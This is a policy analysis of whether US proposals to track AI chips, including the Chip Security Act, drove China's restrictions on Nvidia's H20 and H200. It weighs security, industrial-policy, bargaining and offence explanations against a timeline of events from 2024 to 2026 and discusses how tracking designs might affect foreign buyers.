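The US proposals probably did not cause China's restrictions on Nvidia's chips. Chinese regulators were already discouraging purchases of the H20 in 2024, months before Congress had a bill on tracking chips, because they wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But the proposals made the restrictions much easier to defend, since the CAC could cite American politicians instead of offering evidence. They may also have affected when the CAC acted, though several other events in July 2025 could explain the timing. The US could design tracking that foreign buyers would find easier to trust, but this would probably do more to reassure Malaysia than to change Chinese policy.

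### Four explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What Beijing wanted | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Security | To stop Washington from tracking or disabling chips in China | Strict rules for sensitive users, and restrictions that follow the progress of US tracking plans |
| Domestic industry | To give Huawei and other Chinese chip makers more customers | Pressure that predates the tracking bill, affects other foreign brands and eases when Chinese chips run short |
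| Bargaining | To get something from Washington, or avoid owing it something | Action timed to trade talks, and relief after US concessions |
| Offence | To answer insulting remarks by US officials | A sudden change after the remarks, whatever the chip's design |

More than one of these explanations can be true. The Cyberspace Administration of China is responsible for security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for industry, so the two could support the same restriction for different reasons.

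### The campaign began in 2024

The best evidence for the domestic-industry explanation is a Bloomberg report from September 2024, which the Taipei Times (2024) republished. In the preceding months, several regulators, including the industry ministry, had told companies to use fewer Nvidia chips. They did this through "window guidance", which does not have the force of law. Bloomberg's sources said the regulators wanted to help Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon gain market share, and to prepare companies for further US restrictions. The sources did not mention tracking or kill switches.

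The regulators also wanted Chinese companies to build the best AI systems possible, and would tolerate foreign chips where necessary. Some companies ignored the guidance and rushed to buy H20s before an expected American ban, while buying some Huawei chips to please Beijing.

Beijing treated the H200 in much the same way two years later, discouraging purchases in general but letting large companies buy some. The policy's main features were therefore in place before Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025.

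American policy helped to cause the 2024 guidance through export controls rather than the tracking proposals. A country that expects its supplier to cut it off has good reason to look for another, whether or not the supplier's products contain a tracker.

Investors reacted similarly to the 2024 guidance and the 2025 letters. Meyer (2024), in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*, reported that shares in Cambricon and the chip manufacturer SMIC, both partly state-owned, rose by 20%, the most the Shanghai exchange allows in a day. Cambricon's shares hit the same limit when Bloomberg reported the letters to H20 buyers in August 2025, according to the article that Advisor Perspectives republished. Share prices don't show what officials were thinking, but investors evidently expected the same companies to benefit whether or not there were allegations of backdoors.

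### Intel faced a similar accusation without a tracking bill

A Chinese organisation accused an American chip maker of spying before the Chip Security Act was introduced. In October 2024 the Cyber Security Association of China said that the operating systems embedded in all Intel processors were vulnerable to backdoors created by the US National Security Agency, according to CNN (2024). China Daily's *Chinese cyber association calls for review of Intel products* reports that the association also accused Intel of using remote management features to watch its customers. The CAC raised roughly the same fears about the H20 nine months later.

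The association named some real flaws in Intel's processors, such as GhostRace and Indirector, but combined them with political grievances unrelated to whether the processors are safe to use. It complained that Intel had benefited from the CHIPS and Science Act, a US law that subsidises chip manufacturing, and had stopped supplying the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

The association is an industry group rather than a regulator, but its chairman, Zhao Zeliang, was a deputy director of the CAC until the end of 2023. Trivium China's *Cybersecurity Association of China calls for cybersecurity review into Intel* (2024) said it was unclear whether the CAC had prompted the accusation or the association was being overzealous. It also called the CAC's formal security reviews a "political pressure mechanism", which the regulator had used against Micron and the ride-hailing company Didi.

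The Intel case also offers some support for the view that the US bills mattered. The Chinese government had taken no substantial action against Intel by July 2025, whereas officials were pressing the H20's buyers within about two weeks of the summons. One difference is that the CAC could cite an American tracking bill, which the association could not do in Intel's case.

But Beijing had practical reasons to leave Intel alone. CNN noted that restricting Intel's products could worsen China's shortage of AI chips, and that several state-linked agencies had ordered Intel processors for AI work that year. The different outcomes are therefore weak evidence that the bills changed what Beijing did.

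### Why July 2025?

Something turned a quiet campaign into a public accusation, and there are too many candidates:

- **15 July:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on television why the United States would sell China the H20 again, just as Nvidia was announcing its return.
- **21 July:** China's Ministry of State Security warned about backdoors in foreign technology. The White House published its AI Action Plan, which backed location verification, the same week.
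- **28 and 29 July:** US and Chinese officials held trade talks in Stockholm.
- **29 July:** Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC.
- **31 July:** The CAC summoned Nvidia.

Lutnick said that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", and that Washington had decided to sell China its "fourth best" product (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). Some Chinese officials found such statements "insulting", according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission then stepped up their efforts to promote Chinese chips.

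The Financial Times account is the best evidence for the offence explanation, but it also suggests that offence was not the original cause. The agencies responded to the insult by intensifying a policy they had followed since 2024.

Lutnick had also indicated that Washington was selling the H20 to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which would have given Chinese officials a reason to resist the chip even if they didn't care about his tone. Geopolitechs wrote that scepticism about the chip rose sharply in China after Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down its quality and said that selling it could limit Huawei's growth.

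Resentment at being sold the fourth-best chip explains later events less well. When President Trump allowed sales of the far more powerful H200 in December 2025, Beijing temporarily froze purchases.

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act 12 weeks before the CAC cited it. Asia Times reports that the bill received little or no significant media attention when he introduced it. Washington was blocking H20 exports for most of those 12 weeks, so Chinese officials had few new purchases to discourage. The delay is therefore not strong evidence that Beijing had little concern about the bill.

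The chip's return in mid-July is consistent with almost every explanation for China's restrictions. Nvidia's new order was worth about $3.6 billion, according to Asia Times, and companies were about to install those chips in Chinese data centres. Officials worried about either off switches or Huawei's sales would have wanted to act before the chips arrived.

### Was Beijing bargaining?

Chen considered the summons a political signal aimed mainly at a domestic audience. But by questioning the H20 while letting sales continue, China could also present itself as able to stop buying, and remind Washington that access to the Chinese market depended on American behaviour.

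The timing supports this only modestly. The CAC acted two days after the Stockholm talks ended, but a threat would have been more useful before them.

Beijing may instead have wanted to avoid owing Washington a favour. Lutnick had said that the United States would release H20s as China delivered rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the H20. If the chip was a security risk and China had not asked for it, Washington would have little basis for demanding something in return. This explanation fits the public statements well, but no Chinese official has confirmed it.

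If Beijing was bargaining for access to better chips, it should have welcomed Trump's decision on the H200. There is also no public sign that Beijing ever offered to clear the H20 in exchange for a specific concession. Trade politics may have influenced the tone and timing of the accusation, but they do not explain more than two years of pressure to buy Chinese chips.

### Did Beijing react to the bill's progress?

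If tracking was Beijing's main concern, its restrictions should have tightened as the Chip Security Act advanced and eased when lawmakers softened or neglected it. Comparing the two gives a rough test:

| Period | Tracking proposals in Washington | Chinese policy on Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Think-tank proposals | Regulators discourage H20 purchases |
| May to mid-July 2025 | Lawmakers introduce the Chip Security Act | No known new restriction, but Washington is blocking H20 sales |
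| Mid-July to August 2025 | The AI Action Plan backs location verification, while a new draft of the bill disclaims any order for a kill switch | The CAC summons Nvidia, and officials send letters to buyers |
| September to November 2025 | The bill awaits a committee vote | The CAC stops orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, and regulators bar foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres |
| March to July 2026 | A House committee approves the bill, and Huizenga offers it for the defence bill | Officials let large companies buy some H200s |
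| November to early December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to include it in the defence bill | Officials withhold approval for large H200 imports |

The timing of China's restrictions does not match the progress of the tracking bill. Beijing's strictest known measures came in autumn 2025, when the bill was stalled. It then allowed some H200 purchases in July 2026, shortly after Huizenga had tried to attach the bill to the defence bill. The mismatch is even greater for individual chips, because Beijing publicly alleged backdoors in the H20, which the bill did not then cover, and made exceptions for the H200, which the bill would cover.

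The absence of a tracking law is only limited evidence that the proposals did not cause China's restrictions. A cautious regulator might act on a proposal because it would be too late by the time American companies had built the mechanism into their chips. Many of the dates for China's actions are also only the dates of news reports. But Beijing relaxed its restrictions while the bill was advancing, which would be odd if the bill were the reason for them.

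An explanation based on supply and demand fits the record better. According to a Reuters caption that the Washington Examiner reproduced in 2026, China let three of its largest technology companies buy H200s in January as it tried to balance its AI needs against domestic development. Officials made similar exceptions in July because companies were short of computing power.

Beijing's security concern could still be sincere. In August 2025, Bloomberg's sources listed tracking and remote shutdown as one of Beijing's two concerns, along with the domestic chip industry. Chen's sources close to the CAC also described a fear of future shutdowns. Security seems to better explain why the armed forces and critical infrastructure faced the strictest limits, while industrial policy better explains how many chips everyone else could buy.

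### Cause, justification or timing?

People who say the US proposals "led to" China's restrictions may mean that the proposals caused the restrictions, made them easier to defend or changed their timing. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

The US proposals are unlikely to have caused China's restrictions. Beijing had already discouraged H20 purchases in 2024, so it would almost certainly have done so again once the chip returned in July 2025, even if nobody in Congress had suggested tracking chips. The proposals might have made the pressure somewhat stronger, but the later restrictions do not follow the bill closely enough to show this.

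Geopolitechs gives the proposals a bigger role, calling the American plans for location verification the CAC's "key reason" for getting involved. This may be right about the CAC. Bloomberg's 2024 report named only the industry ministry as a source of the guidance, whereas the CAC made the public accusation in 2025, and plans to put tracking functions in chips gave a security agency an obvious reason to take an interest. But the CAC joined a campaign that other officials had already started.

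The strongest claim is that the proposals made the policy easier to defend. The CAC had no public test result, so its short statement relied largely on American lawmakers' plans. Xinhua's English version, carried by China Daily (2025), repeated the point for foreign readers.

Chinese commentators went further than the regulator. Asia Times quotes the technology columnist Wang Xinxi, who wrote that Nvidia might already have added location tracking even though Congress had not passed the bill. Another writer, Chen Kai, argued that companies using Chinese chips would win in the end. The bill was public and had sponsors from both parties, so the commentators could present a suspicion about Nvidia as something Americans had practically admitted.

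American officials helped China justify its restrictions. Five days after China summoned Nvidia, a senior US official said that Washington was discussing "software or physical changes" that would make chips easier to locate, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia published its long denial of backdoors the same day. A Chinese buyer could believe that denial and still worry that the next generation of chips would be built to be tracked.

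The proposals may have changed the timing of the summons, but this is unproven. If a US proposal did prompt it, the AI Action Plan was more likely the cause than the bill, because the White House published the plan only about a week before. Chen also mentions that Beijing may have wanted to respond to the plan. But Lutnick's remarks, the trade talks and Nvidia's new order all came within about two weeks of the summons, and any of them could have had the same effect.

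Dated copies of the letters to Chinese companies would help answer this question, since Bloomberg's sources gave only rough dates. If officials sent the earliest letters before 15 July, neither Lutnick's remarks nor the Action Plan could have prompted them.

### Would compulsory tracking cost American companies sales?

American opponents of the Chip Security Act worry more about buyers in other countries than about persuading the CAC. ITI (2025), a technology trade group, wrote to lawmakers in September 2025 that Chinese chip makers could market their products as "tracking-free" if the bill passed. Customers in allied countries would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones they might consider more private. ITI preferred the AI Action Plan's recommendation to study location verification.

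The Semiconductor Industry Association has similarly argued that a hurried law requiring unproven security features could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies". In March 2026, DQ India's opinion article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argued that a mandate would create the impression of growing US government control over American AI technology. It accepted that companies might have good commercial reasons to verify locations themselves, so it objected more to the government's role than to the technology.

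Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist in Washington, argued in Asia Times in 2025 that tracking chips in real time was not feasible at scale, that hackers would target the tracking system, and that honest American companies would pay for it and report many false alarms. The feasibility objection looks weaker now that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. The other two still apply, and a hacked database of chip locations would embarrass the United States far more if the government had made everyone join it.

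Supporters reply that tracking would increase exports, because Washington refuses or delays some sales for fear that the chips will be diverted. On 18 June 2026 six companies that sell tracking and security technology wrote to congressional leaders, predicting "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Kip Levin, who runs GeoComply, one of the six, said location verification would let legitimate buyers prove that they were following the rules.

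NBC News points out that the six companies would probably profit from the bill. GeoComply already checks customers' locations for companies such as Amazon Prime Video and the BBC, so it would be well placed to win business from chip exporters. The companies' financial interest is a reason to discount the confidence they express in the letter, though opponents such as Nvidia's trade association also have money at stake.

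The bill's sponsors make the same argument. In a March 2026 letter to Secretary Lutnick, published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026), two of them wrote that new ways to detect diversion would let companies sell with "greater peace of mind". They conceded that no tool was foolproof. But they asked Lutnick, whose remarks had irritated Beijing, to start implementing parts of the bill before Congress passed it, which could have made him responsible for tracking the chips.

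Others support the bill mainly because of smuggling. *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026), an editorial in the Washington Examiner, relied on the Super Micro prosecution and hardly discussed foreign buyers' trust. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told NBC News that the United States should use technical measures if they could help against diversion.

Opponents and supporters may both be right, because they are thinking of different customers. A company in Malaysia or Indonesia that is waiting for an American licence may happily accept tracking if it gets its chips sooner, but a company in Germany that can already buy as many chips as it wants would lose privacy and get nothing in return.

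Which effect is bigger depends on numbers that neither camp has provided. Suppose a fifth of a chip maker's foreign sales go to countries where Washington hesitates to approve large orders, and compulsory tracking costs it 2% of its sales everywhere else. To make up the loss, sales to the hesitant fifth would have to grow by:

0.8 × 2% ÷ 0.2 = 8%

That seems achievable if tracking leads Washington to approve bigger orders. If Washington requires tracking but approves no more sales than before, the company is worse off. Supporters therefore need both a working tracker and a commitment from the Commerce Department to approve more sales.

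The March 2026 version of the bill would have required Commerce to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips were with American ones, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged lawmakers to vote for it. Those assessments could have shown whether buyers were leaving American chips, although it would have been hard to tell whether they left because of tracking, prices or better Chinese chips.

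Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign cloud companies is an earlier test, and the first reactions illustrate the trust problem. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by TechRadar, described the requirement as "hardware-level location tracking", although Fleet Intelligence is software. A Chinese competitor's sales department could make the same mistake.

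China matters less to this argument than it did in 2025. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there, as Faisal reported in December 2026. The sales at risk are mostly in countries that can choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

### Could a different design answer the charge?

The CAC has not published conditions for clearing the H20. This is weak evidence against the view that security concerns drove China's restrictions, since a regulator that mainly wanted a technical fix could have asked for one. Lawmakers and chip makers can still judge possible changes by what a suspicious buyer could check.

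Nvidia could publish the source code of any firmware that answers pings, as it has done with the Fleet Intelligence agent. Outsiders could then compile the code to confirm that it matches what the chip runs. This would show what the tracking function does, but not what the rest of the firmware does. Publishing all of the firmware would be far more convincing, but Nvidia would be reluctant to show Huawei how its chips work.

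CSET has suggested having an independent operator run the ping servers. A buyer in Malaysia might well prefer this to reporting directly to Nvidia or the US government, especially if the operator kept the detailed records to itself and passed on only whether a chip seemed to be in a forbidden country. The CAC would be much harder to satisfy, because BIS would certify the operator. An operator that both governments accepted would solve this, but neither has shown any interest in creating one.

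Inspection answers the backdoor charge most directly, because it does not require the exporter to add anything to the chip. The company could then truthfully tell its customers that the law had not changed their hardware. But the CAC would hardly welcome American inspectors in a Chinese data centre. The Chinese government might accept local inspectors, but the US government would then have to trust their reports.

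In the June amendment, Huizenga (2026) also asks Commerce to develop incentives for the chip industry to adopt security mechanisms. Washington could, for example, process licences faster for buyers who agree to location checks. That would suit the Malaysian company and leave the German one alone, which would address much of the industry's objection. It would catch fewer smugglers, because they would not volunteer, but BIS might at least be able to use their refusals to decide whom to look at first.

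Congress could forbid Commerce to require a kill switch and forbid exporters to install one without the owner's consent. The bill's supporters sometimes talk as if it already banned remote disabling. FDD Action says a clause in the March version "ensures" that the required mechanisms do not affect how a chip functions. The June text does not ensure this.

A ban on remote shutdown would still allow location checks. Nvidia could then answer the CAC's two allegations separately, admitting to tracking while pointing to the law against remote shutdown. Foster would have to drop operating licences or at least make them optional, and some supporters of strict export controls would regret losing the chance to switch off smuggled chips.

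Chinese officials would surely point out that a ban would not rule out secret action by an intelligence agency and that a later Congress could repeal it. But a German or Malaysian buyer has less reason to expect a conflict with Washington and might find a clear legal ban reassuring.
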